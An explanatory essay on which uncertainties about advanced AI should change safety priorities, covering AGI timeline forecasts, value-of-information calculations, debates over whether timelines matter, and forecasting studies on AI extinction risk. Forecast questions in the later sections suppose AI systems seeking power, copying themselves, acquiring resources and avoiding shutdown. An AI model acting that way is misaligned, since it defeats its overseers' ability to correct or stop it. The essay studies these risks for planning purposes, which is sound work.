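# Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety: which unknowns about advanced AI should change priorities

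## What the question is and what is uncertain about advanced AI

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including the extreme case of AI systems taking control of the world against human wishes. Much of its work prepares for systems that do not exist yet. Nobody knows when those systems will arrive, who will build them, how they will work or how hard it will be to make them safe, but people in the field still have to choose what to work on. A researcher with five years available could work on a theory that may take all five to become useful, or on tests for next year's models. Which is the better use of her time depends partly on these unknowns.

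Only some of those facts should affect her choice. An unknown is decision-relevant when at least one credible answer to it would change which choice is best. If the same project is best whatever the answer, she can set the question aside, even if she finds it fascinating.

The phrase goes back to a talk that Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave in January 2017 under the title *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*. His central question was what to work on. He asked what portfolio of work the whole community should want and how uncertainty about AI affects the answer, and he offered a way of framing the problem without trying to solve it. His list of unknowns had four groups:

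- Timelines. When will artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) arrive? How fast or discontinuous will progress be? How explosive could an intelligence explosion be, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI?
- Development setting. How many major research groups will there be, and will industry, government or academia develop AGI? Will there be arms races? How open will development be, and how far will systems still in development run ahead of those in use?
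- Technology. Which techniques will the first AGI use, and how transparent will early systems be? Will they remain tool-like? Will AI have game-changing effects before AGI?
- Safety work. If a catastrophe comes, what will probably have caused it? How much effort will go into preventing one, and into which problems?

Some of these questions now have partial answers. Companies are building the leading systems. On technology, the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay, that nine years earlier there were no large language models and no transformers, the network design behind them. Anyone who tailored safety work to the leading technique in January 2017 was probably preparing for the wrong kind of system. It is still very uncertain when advanced AI will arrive.

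Cotton-Barratt also gave a test for which unknowns affect a decision, conditions that make an unknown worth trying to change, and a formula. The formula multiplies the probability of a scenario by the leverage of work aimed at it, which is how much good the work does if that scenario is the real one.

Safety work takes many forms. Technical researchers try to train models that reliably do what their developers intend, which they call alignment. They also study how models work internally, test them for dangerous abilities and build monitoring to catch misbehaviour. Governance specialists work on laws, standards and treaties. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project forecasts AI development, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he wants engineers to build devices to verify a US–China agreement on AI, and policy people to push for chip tracking and whistleblower protections. Other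 people build the field by training students, founding organisations or writing books.

Researchers help set AI safety priorities when they choose a topic or an employer, and funders do so when they choose which researchers to fund. AI companies decide how many staff and how much computing power to devote to safety, and whether to hold a model back. Governments decide what to require of companies and what to negotiate with each other. An unknown can matter to one of these groups and hardly at all to another. For example, whether advanced AI arrives in 2028 or 2038 might determine whether a student should start a doctorate, but it doesn't affect a company's need to secure a model it has already trained.

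### Reading a forecast of dates

Forecasters who take their uncertainty seriously do not name a year. They give a probability distribution, which spreads 100% over all the possible dates. Here is an invented one for the arrival of some machine:

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Year 2 | 20% | 30% |
| Year 3 | 15% | 45% |
| Year 4 | 10% | 55% |
| Year 5 | 10% | 65% |
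| Years 6 to 10 | 15% | 80% |
| Years 11 to 25 | 10% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here year 2, but there is a 70% chance that the machine will not have arrived by the end of that year. The median is the date by which arrival is as likely as not, which falls in year 4. An 80% interval leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability, so it runs from the end of year 1 to the end of year 25, with a 20% chance that arrival falls outside it. The mode and the median are close together near the start because the distribution has a long tail to the right. Most published AI forecasts have this shape.

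Odds compare the probabilities of two possibilities. The probability of arrival is 30% in the first two years and 70% after that, so the odds are 3 to 7.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of what it would yield in each case multiplied by the probability of that case. Consider two projects that do good only if they finish before the machine arrives. One takes five years, would do 10 units of good, and has a 35% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 3.5. The other takes one year, would do 3 units of good, and has a 90% chance, so its expected value is 2.7. The five-year project is the better bet, even though it will probably finish too late. A planner who looked only at the mode, or only at the median, would have rejected it.

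### How wide the uncertainty about dates is

As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading laboratories. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics, including Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May. AI is weaker at long, messy work whose results can't be checked automatically. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes an AI agent that was managing a café in Stockholm in July. It had hired two baristas and arranged the electricity and broadband, but in two months it had run the bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000.

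How far such systems are from the thresholds that worry people depends a good deal on which threshold is used. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), produced a median date for AGI of 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. A February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that existing systems already count as AGI. Ord prefers to forecast transformative AI, by which he means AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the global rate of technological progress. He prefers this because many plans need to produce results before that point.

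Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, is a leading figure among those who expect AI soon, but his probability distribution for its arrival is very broad. Forethought reported in March 2026 that his mode for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord translated this into a 28% chance that such AI would arrive in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore almost two thirds of the probability. Ord also doubts that the median is safe to quote alone, since almost everyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean between three and five.

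Those March figures are out of date. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its medians for the same milestone about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI agents had improved at coding faster than the team expected. Another update followed in August, and a reader's comment beneath that post quoted Kokotajlo's new numbers: a median of November 2028, which now falls in the same year as his mode, and a 23% chance of arrival by the end of 2027.

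In August the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts, including these newer dates, assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, say, a government stepping in to slow it. Anyone who expects a serious slowdown should therefore expect later dates. The team also disagrees internally. In April, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland both forecast when a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to code, and Lifland's median was two years later. Readers of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out in August that the two men's forecasts for expert-level AI had not moved any closer together, and got the reply that this was somewhat concerning.

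Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, forecasts a different event, the full automation of AI research and development. He has given it about a 25% chance of happening within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Under the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he restated this as dates, with the 25% point around the middle of 2028 and the median around early 2031. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, also from April, gives his probability for the end of 2028 as a little below 30%, up from around 15%. He calls his guesses unstable, and this one nearly doubled between updates. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's median for the same event was the end of 2028 as of late July. Two well-informed people who follow the same evidence therefore differ by about two years on one fairly well-defined milestone.

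Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years, and he gave the same median when Wiblin (2026) interviewed him on 2 July. His forecast is later than Greenblatt's partly because they use different milestones. Ord means AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that has at least doubled the pace of science. A company might automate its own research some time before AI meets either condition.

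A broader panel of experts expects AGI later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports a median forecast of 2050 for the year when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Its definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The later date may partly reflect the time experts will take to agree.

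| Forecast | Milestone | Median | Also stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | November 2028 | 23% by end of 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | End of 2028 | |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Early 2031 | 25% by about mid-2028 |
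| Ord, July 2026 | AI that could take over the world and has doubled the pace of science | 2038 | 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, given in March |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, June 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 | |

These are considered judgements, not measurements, and past AI forecasts have missed in both directions. More data about current models would narrow the spread somewhat, but much of the spread comes from questions that nobody has found a good way to test. Wiblin picks out four such questions. The first is how wide a range of skills an AI needs before it can carry on AI research by itself, since being a great coder is clearly not enough. The second is whether today's training methods leave out something crucial, such as the ability to learn from few examples. The third is how far the gains from heavy training on tasks with automatically checkable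 answers carry over to work without them, which outsiders do not know. The fourth is what automated research would achieve if the computing power for experiments stayed scarce. Wiblin thinks progress might only double in speed, or might go ten or twenty times faster.

He adds a partial explanation for the long right-hand tails. The AI industry is on track to take a huge share of all chip production by 2030, and after that it can no longer grow by diverting production from phones and games. If the decisive advances have not come by then, progress may well slow.

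Ord summarises the timing question as "We don't know", and he worries about how officials will use that answer. A minister who hears that experts find both 2028 and 2045 credible may feel free to pick whichever is more convenient. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord compares the situation to a town beside a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan, because a year is too short to build defences against the lava. It should also start building those defences, because it may have ten years.

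## When an unknown matters to a decision

An unknown can matter to one decision but not to another, so judging its relevance requires naming the decision first. In Ord's example of a town beside a volcano, the date of the eruption does not affect whether the town should draw up an evacuation plan, but it does affect how much the town should spend on defences against the lava.

A person choosing among several options can list what each would yield under each credible answer to an unknown. Given the probabilities she now assigns to those answers, one option has the highest expected value. The unknown is decision-relevant if another option would yield more under at least one of those answers.

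Whether an unknown matters to a decision depends on the decision-maker's options as much as on the world. A forecast can't help a graduate choose a job if she has already ruled out all but one. If a second employer then makes her an offer, a question she was right to ignore before may determine which job she should take.

### Changing a variable and planning around it

An unknown can enter a decision in two ways. People can try to change it, or they can take it as given and pick work that suits its likely values. For the first, Cotton-Barratt gave three conditions that a good target should meet:

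- We can significantly affect the variable.
- The variable significantly affects the probability of a good outcome.
- We know which direction is good.

The benefit of trying to change a variable is roughly how far we can move it times how much each step matters, scaled down for doubt about direction, so a serious failure on any one of these makes the variable a poor target. Suppose a push in the right direction does as much good as a push in the wrong direction does harm. At 75% confidence in the direction, the expected benefit is half what it would be at certainty, and at 50% it is zero, however hard we push.

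Cotton-Barratt's example of a good target was the amount of well-directed safety work, because one more capable researcher adds to it and hardly anyone thinks the world would be safer with less. His example of a bad target was timelines. A single researcher can barely change when a whole industry achieves advanced AI, and people disagree about whether earlier or later is better. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives reasons on both sides. A later date leaves society more time to learn and prepare, and probably lowers the risk that AI systems take over. It also means more years of exposure to engineered pandemics and great-power war before very advanced AI could help prevent them, and a greater chance that an authoritarian state leads. Two people at Forethought estimated how well the future would go if takeover were avoided, and both got the best result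 for arrival around 2035. They added that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have favoured an early date.

Some people dispute that timelines make a bad target. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which protests and lobbies for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced models. She is certain that slower development is better, and a movement that changes government policy might shift the arrival of advanced AI by years, which one researcher could not do. Timelines can therefore be a reasonable target for a campaign or a government even if they are a poor one for a doctoral student.

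A variable can matter to a decision even if nobody is trying to change it. The logician Janina Hosiasson gave an example in 1931, which Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. A photographer has to decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, where he can take his pictures only if the weather is fine. He can't change the weather, but his decision depends on it. Similarly, Cotton-Barratt said that a variable outside our control matters if we would want to do different work at different values of it, and he gave 5-year and 50-year timelines as the example. A researcher with fifty years could train students who go on to train their own, but with only five she would have to rely mostly on people and methods that already exist.

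### What finding out would be worth

The yes-or-no test is too crude for deciding whether to spend a month on a forecast. An unknown passes the test even if the only answer that would change someone's choice is very unlikely. Decision analysts therefore quantify how much an unknown matters by calculating the value of information.

The engineer Ronald Howard explained what information is worth to a decision with the example of a clairvoyant who offers, for a fee, to reveal an uncertain quantity. He argued that the most a company should pay is its expected profit with the clairvoyant's help minus its expected profit without it. He developed this idea in papers from 1966 and 1967, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. The statisticians Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer had published similar work in 1961.

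In symbols, let p(s) be the probability of answer s, and u(a, s) the payoff of option a if s is the true answer. Then:

Value of perfect information = Σₛ p(s) · maxₐ u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)

Both terms involve averaging over the possible answers and picking the best option, but in a different order. In the first term, the chooser learns the answer before picking, so she gets the best available payoff in every case. In the second, she has to pick one option for all cases. The probabilities appear in both terms because, before she learns the answer, she can only average over what it might be.

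Suppose a funder can pay for one of two programmes. Programme S prepares for AI that comes soon, and programme L builds up research that matures slowly. The funder thinks there is a 30% chance that AI comes soon.

| | AI comes early (30%) | AI comes late (70%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme S | 10 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Programme L | 1 | 8 | 5.9 |
| Whichever suits the true answer | 10 | 8 | 8.6 |

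Without more information, the funder should choose L, which has an expected value of 5.9, compared with 5.8 for S. If she knew in advance which case held, she would choose S in the early case and L in the late one, for an expected value of 8.6. Perfect information is therefore worth 8.6 − 5.9 = 2.7, nearly half the expected value of the grant without it.

No clairvoyant is available, but a forecasting team might be right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. It would report "early" with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. After that report, the chance of early arrival is 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 63%, and S is the better programme. After a report of "late", the chance falls to about 10%, and L is better. Following the reports yields an expected value of 7.5, so the team's work is worth 7.5 − 5.9 = 1.6, which is 59% of the value of perfect information.

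The two programmes have equal expected value when 10p + 4(1 − p) = p + 8(1 − p), which gives p = 4/13, or about 31%. The funder should choose L below that probability and S above it. The next table shows how the value of finding out changes with her starting probability.

| Chance of early arrival | Best choice now | Worth of perfect information | Worth of an 80% accurate report |
|---|---|---|---|
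| 10% | L | 0.9 | 0 |
| 30% | L | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| About 31% | Tie | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 50% | S | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 80% | S | 0.8 | 0 |

Information is worth most when the two programmes are tied in expected payoff. She is most uncertain about the date at 50%, but learning it is worth less there because S is already well ahead, so the information is less likely to prevent a serious mistake. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, cites proofs that information is worth most at the point of indifference for a common class of two-option problems, and an older result that greater uncertainty does not always make information more valuable. If she has to choose a programme today, her choice also matters least near the tie. At 30%, the wrong choice lowers her expected payoff by 0.1.

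In the first row, she starts with a 10% chance of early arrival. A report of "early" would raise that to 31%, exactly the point where switching and not switching are equally good. She would gain nothing by switching, so the report is worth nothing to her, even though it would score well on informativeness, a measure forecasters use for how far an answer is expected to move a belief.

Suppose someone improves programme S so that it yields 8.5 if AI comes late and still yields 10 if it comes early. S now beats L in both cases, and its expected payoff is 8.95. Perfect information has no value here, because the funder would choose S whatever she learned about the timing. She still puts 30% on early AI and 70% on late, but that uncertainty is no longer relevant to her choice.

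Howard's own example shows that two unknowns in the same decision can differ greatly in how much they are worth learning. A company is bidding for a contract. In his units, its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Without further information, the best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning the cost would add 1/96, while learning the rival's bid would add 27/96, doubling the expected profit. The range for the rival's bid is only twice as wide as the range for the cost, but knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much. If the company knew the rival's bid, it could bid just under it or stay out, whereas knowing its own cost would only shift its bid within a narrow range. Managers who studied their costs first because they had the records to hand would be starting with the less valuable question.

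Decision-makers can also easily pay too much for an imperfect study. Bickel describes an oil company that values a possible well at $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million. For $2 million it can buy a seismic survey whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value. Perfect information would be worth $3.96 million to a risk-neutral company, about twice the survey's price. Bickel's formulas value the survey at only about a fifth of that, or $0.8 million, despite the 0.5 correlation. For a company as cautious as the one in his example, the survey is worth about $1.3 million. Both values are below the $2 million price, so the company should not buy the survey.

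### Good's theorem and the price of learning

Information never had negative value in these cases, and the mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds in general. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability of winning based on everything they know to one based only on the jockey, if both are correct on their own evidence.

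Good's proof, as Torsell sets it out, compares two plans. On the first plan a person makes an observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on, and then picks the best option given the result. On the second she picks at once. For every result, the first plan yields at least as much as any fixed choice would, because she picks the option with the highest expected payoff for that result. Adding up over the results, weighted by their probabilities:

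Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxₐ E[u(a) | Eₖ] ≥ maxₐ Σₖ P(Eₖ) · E[u(a) | Eₖ]

The right-hand side is the expected value of choosing now. The two sides are equal only when a single option is best whatever the result. Someone who has seen the result can still choose what she would have chosen without it, so the chance to see it can't lower her expected payoff.

The theorem is about expectations, so true information can still hurt in a particular case. In Howard's bidding problem, learning the cost leaves the company's profit unchanged with probability 19/32, raises it with probability 6/32 and lowers it with probability 7/32. The company should still accept the information if it is free, because the gains are larger on average than the losses.

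Good assumed that the person maximises expected utility, that she revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule, and that the observation costs nothing. Observing must not alter the events on which her options depend. She also needs precise probabilities, which few people can defend for advanced AI. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for such beliefs. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false".

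In AI safety, the assumption that most obviously fails is that learning is free, partly because learning takes time and options lose value in the meantime. Suppose the funder's study takes a year, and starting programme S a year late would reduce its yield in the early case to 4. Even a perfectly accurate study is then worth 0.9 instead of 2.7. If the delay reduced S's yield to 1 or less, the study would be worth nothing, because by the time she learned that AI was coming early, she could do no better than L.

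Attention is scarce too. In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, Miles Brundage (2022), then at OpenAI, guessed that people had already put at least dozens of person-years, and possibly hundreds or thousands, into researching and discussing when AGI will arrive. He doubted that even correct forecasts had helped much. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images, and they were right. They still had to examine each system as it appeared and coordinate with other organisations, and he thinks nobody could have anticipated some of the risks they found.

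Some findings can cause harm. One reply to Brundage warned that research on AI timelines could shorten them, because people who come to expect AI in their lifetimes may be motivated to build it. This would also break Good's assumption about looking, since the study would change the date it was meant to estimate. A funder who commissions such work has to consider what other people will do with the answer, which her table of payoffs does not include.

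### Do timelines change what anyone should do?

Timelines are the most discussed unknown in AI safety, but several people who work in the field think they matter much less to decisions than the amount of discussion suggests. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued this for his own line of work in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022). He estimated, deliberately generously, that it would take about 18 months to implement, test and deploy the best alignment idea available at any given time. If AI's rapid takeoff is further away than that, he argued, researchers should be improving their understanding and looking for better ideas, whether they have ten years or a hundred.

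For recruitment, he set the threshold at about five years, because a brilliant newcomer might need three to five years of study before making important progress. If more time than that remained, he thought the field should invest heavily in training. He accepted that the difference between 10, 30 and 100 years might matter a great deal to humanity's chances of survival, but he claimed it would not change most of the decisions people face.

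One commenter objected that "better ideas" covers very different projects. Work on defining agency might be hugely useful but only after many years, while better ways of confining an AI system might gain a few weeks, so the deadline ought to affect the choice between them. Wentworth agreed that this was a crux. He expects worthwhile foundational work to solve problems that hold back many approaches at once, so that it helps short-term methods along the way, and he is sceptical of foundational work that doesn't. If he is right, one kind of project is best at almost any date, like the improved programme S. Anyone who thinks the deepest work has no benefit until it is finished has reason to disagree with him.

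Daniel Paleka argued that if advanced AI arrives within ten years, it will probably resemble current models. If it takes longer, it may not, and tools for understanding today's network designs might fail completely. Wentworth agreed that this matters for research, but said people should then study which design will succeed first instead of the date. When a date matters only as a clue to something else, direct evidence about that thing would usually be worth more than a forecast of the date. However, Thane Ruthenis warned that good arguments about which design will win would also be easy-to-check suggestions for improving AI.

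In August 2022, Wentworth wrote that most people who estimated timelines were very confident that takeoff would not come within 18 months. Eighteen months from December 2026 is mid-2028, and Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated by then. Greenblatt's median date falls within the five-year window for training new researchers. By Wentworth's reasoning, then, timelines now matter to alignment researchers who find forecasts like Greenblatt's credible, and matter much less to those who are confident that AGI is decades away.

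*Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)* had reached a similar conclusion in 2022. It accepted most of Wentworth's premises but said AGI might be as little as five years away. A timeline that short lowers the value of mentorship and of research that takes many hours of sequential work. It mainly proposed building a secure facility for testing dangerous models. The field would need one eventually, so building it too early would waste little.

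In 2025 Elmore argued more broadly that if every small change in the forecasts alters a plan, the plan is too fragile and its owner should find a more robust one. Her example of a robust plan is a pause, because it does not depend on exactly how capable AI has become. She has also seen forecasts make people's decisions worse. Some give up projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for something quicker, which is usually weaker. Others tell her that a doctorate is obviously out of the question, as if a student could achieve nothing before graduating. They treat the median date as a deadline after which work stops counting, and ignore both the good a project does before it is finished and the large chance that AI comes later.

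Elmore is right about that mistake, and right that most updates should change nothing. A funder who moves from 15% to 20% in the worked example should keep funding L. But a plan that does reasonably well in every case is not necessarily the best plan in every case. Suppose the funder has a third programme, R, that yields 6 whether AI comes early or late. At a 30% chance of early arrival, R beats both S and L, but perfect information would still be worth 2.6 to the funder, because S would yield 10 if AI came early and L would yield 8 if it came late. R is also the best choice only while the chance of early arrival is between about 29% and 33%. Elmore's conclusion follows only for a plan that beats the alternatives at every credible date.

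Even people who might want a pause disagree about whether it is such a plan. Carl Shulman, who studies AI risk, has argued that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when it would matter most, during extremely fast progress. If he is right, when to campaign depends on when that period will come. Elmore thinks that trying to time the push is too clever, and that a movement gains influence by using it. A better forecast of AGI would not settle their disagreement, because it is about how political influence works.

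Brundage applied the sceptical case about timelines to policy. He listed tasks that need progress on any realistic timeline, such as improving risk assessment, getting competent and well-intentioned people into companies and governments, and starting serious regulation. He conceded that one year and a hundred years would call for different actions. One respondent said that the goals on his list may not depend on timelines, but many specific steps towards them do, and reported running into the question about once a week when discussing careers and community-building. *AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022) also disagreed with Brundage, and argued that the best governance strategy changes once timelines differ by more than a couple of years. Its examples include supporting an AI safety community in China and coordinating with national governments.

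The replies to Brundage and the more recent work by Forethought contain enough concrete cases to say whose choices change:

| Who is choosing | More attractive if AI comes early | More attractive if AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | Scaling up the most promising existing methods | New concepts, or with 20 years to go, mentoring and clarifying the problems |
| Organiser recruiting for the field | Finding very promising technical safety researchers | Building up policy expertise, and outreach to school and college students |
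| Political donor | Candidates who already hold influential posts | Candidates for state and junior national posts, who can rise |
| Investor who will give the proceeds to safety work | Shares in today's leading AI companies | Other holdings, in case those companies are overtaken or their valuations crash |

The technical researcher whose reply supplies the first row guessed that between a quarter and a half of AI safety researchers would find better timelines useful for choosing projects. He thought the ratio between deadlines mattered more than the gap in years, so learning whether he had 5 years or 10 would change his work a great deal, but learning whether he had 20 or 25 would hardly change it. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, suggests that even the choice of projects might not change, because work that humans can't finish in time may still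 give early AI researchers a direction to continue in. This argument holds only if those AI researchers are available, and trustworthy enough to use, before the danger arrives.

For large funders, the expected arrival date of AGI can change the size of a grant without changing its purpose. Shulman pointed out in reply to Brundage that if a project pays off only when AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that doubles how much it is worth spending on the project. Some projects could absorb billions of dollars a year, so the difference can determine whether they happen. Brundage replied that he would treat this as a prominent counterexample if he were rewriting the piece. Forethought also finds that funders and researchers can draw different conclusions from the same forecast. For work on preventing AI takeover, it advises experienced people who can start immediately to concentrate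 on earlier dates, and funders to look closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two.

The choice of which American political party to get to know depends unusually sharply on whether advanced AI arrives before or after January 2029, when the next presidential term begins. Within the usual range of forecasts, the arrival date probably doesn't change what someone drafting rules for dangerous models should do, since the same rules would be needed in five years or in seven.

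It is therefore more practical to find the probability at which one's choice would change before looking at the forecasts. Suppose the funder in the example takes "early" to mean fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, and adopts Greenblatt's probability. His April increase from around 15% to just under 30% gives her no reason to leave programme L, but it raises the value of finding out more from 1.35 to almost 2.7.

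## Which questions would change forecasters' minds about AI risk

A funder may know at what probability she would switch programmes and still not know what to investigate, because dozens of questions bear on how dangerous AI is and she can't study them all. In two studies published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure which of these questions would change people's estimates most. As far as its researchers knew, nobody had scored questions about AI this way before. Most of the forecasts date from 2023, so the scores reflect what a few dozen people thought when GPT-4 was new, and some of the questions are now out of date.

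### Scoring a question by how far it would move a belief

Both studies ask whether AI will cause human extinction, or a collapse almost as final, by 2100. Nobody can check the answer for decades, so the researchers look for earlier events that would be evidence about it. For each event, a forecaster estimates the probability of the catastrophe, the probability of the event, and the probability of the catastrophe if the event happens. The probability of the catastrophe if the event doesn't happen can be calculated from these three.

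The score is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that she should expect the answer to remove. It relies on entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that is zero when someone is sure and highest at 50%. For a yes-or-no question with probability p:

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

If U is the catastrophe and c is the earlier event, then:

Score = [H(P(U)) − P(c) · H(P(U | c)) − P(not c) · H(P(U | not c))] ÷ H(P(U))

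At 100%, learning about the event would settle whether the catastrophe will happen. At 0%, the forecaster would learn nothing about it.

A forecaster who puts the risk at 10% might think a certain event has a 20% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 30%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate must fall to 5%, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The entropy of her estimate is 0.469 bits now, and would be 0.881 after the event and 0.286 without it. The probability-weighted average of the last two is 0.405, so the expected reduction is 0.064 bits, or about 13.6%.

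If the event happens, she becomes less certain, because 30% is closer to an even chance than 10% is. Her uncertainty still falls on average, because there is an 80% chance that the event doesn't happen, which would make her more confident that the catastrophe won't happen. The question's score depends heavily on the event's probability. If the event had a 2% chance and would still raise her estimate to 30%, the question would score only about 1%.

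The institute calls this measure "value of information", but the formula contains no choices or payoffs, so informativeness is a better word for it.

### Asking experts what would worry them more

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) sought better questions than forecasting websites already offered. From May 2022 to October 2023, they worked on a method based on hour-long interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-term forecasts. Each interviewee estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, then named events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would raise the estimate a lot, starting with the near future and moving outwards. These events formed a tree showing how each would affect the final probability. The team offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea became one of the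 best questions, and turned the ideas into 75 questions with precise criteria.

Eight superforecasters judged the questions, spending about a minute on each. The team used these quick answers to choose a shortlist, and the superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. They also scored ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites, Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

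| Question | Came from | Resolves by | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, which nobody intended, and experts judge that the world's response has not noticeably cut the risk of a repeat | Interviews | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut large numbers of people out of their savings, elections, travel, the internet, or some housing or jobs | Interviews | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | Interviews | 2030 | 1.68% |
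| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it has sought power | Interviews | 2050 | 1.59% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | Websites | Mid-2027 | 0.28% |

No other website question exceeded 0.28%. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites (p = .025, meaning a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in forty if the two sets were equally informative). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

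People who tried to write informative questions unsurprisingly did better than the websites' users, who were not trying to. The comparison also favoured the interview questions because the same eight superforecasters had already helped to remove the uninformative ones. As a check, the team included two questions drawn at random from those its screening had ranked low. They scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the best website question. But the screening was unreliable. The question about a million deaths, which scored highest, had initially failed it, and about 60 interview questions never got a careful score.

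The averages can also mislead. One superforecaster gave the question about people losing access to their savings or votes a 0.5% chance of coming true, but said this outcome would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. For that person the question scored 25%. The other seven must have averaged about 0.5% for the group average to be 3.55%. The researchers kept the answer in because, with so few people, one extreme view may represent a real faction in a larger group. They also found no statistically significant difference between any two interview questions, so the order within the table means little. The broader finding, that questions written for the purpose scored higher than popular ones, deserves more weight.

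The team also surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI, each of whom answered only a handful of questions. On average, they put the risk of extinction at 16.8%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.25%. Their top question, at 14.71%, was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070. For the superforecasters, the figure for that question was 0.37%, and on average a yes would have made them slightly less worried. They may have reasoned that a world without aligned AGI by 2070 probably has no AGI at all.

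These experts also expected to learn far more from questions resolving between 2050 and 2070 (5.9% on average) than from those resolving by 2030 (0.63%). The answers they expected to be most informative would therefore come too late for anyone who has to act this decade.

### Why people who know the arguments still disagree

The institute's other study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum and met an opponent by video every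 fortnight to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. This small convergence owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited new attention to AI risk from governments and the public. Each group could set out the other's best arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't explain the remaining gap.

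The researchers looked for cruxes by estimating how much the answer to a question should narrow the gap between two people's views on AI risk. The best question resolving by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of that year that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. METR runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do serious harm. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer to this question should narrow the gap more than the answer to any other.

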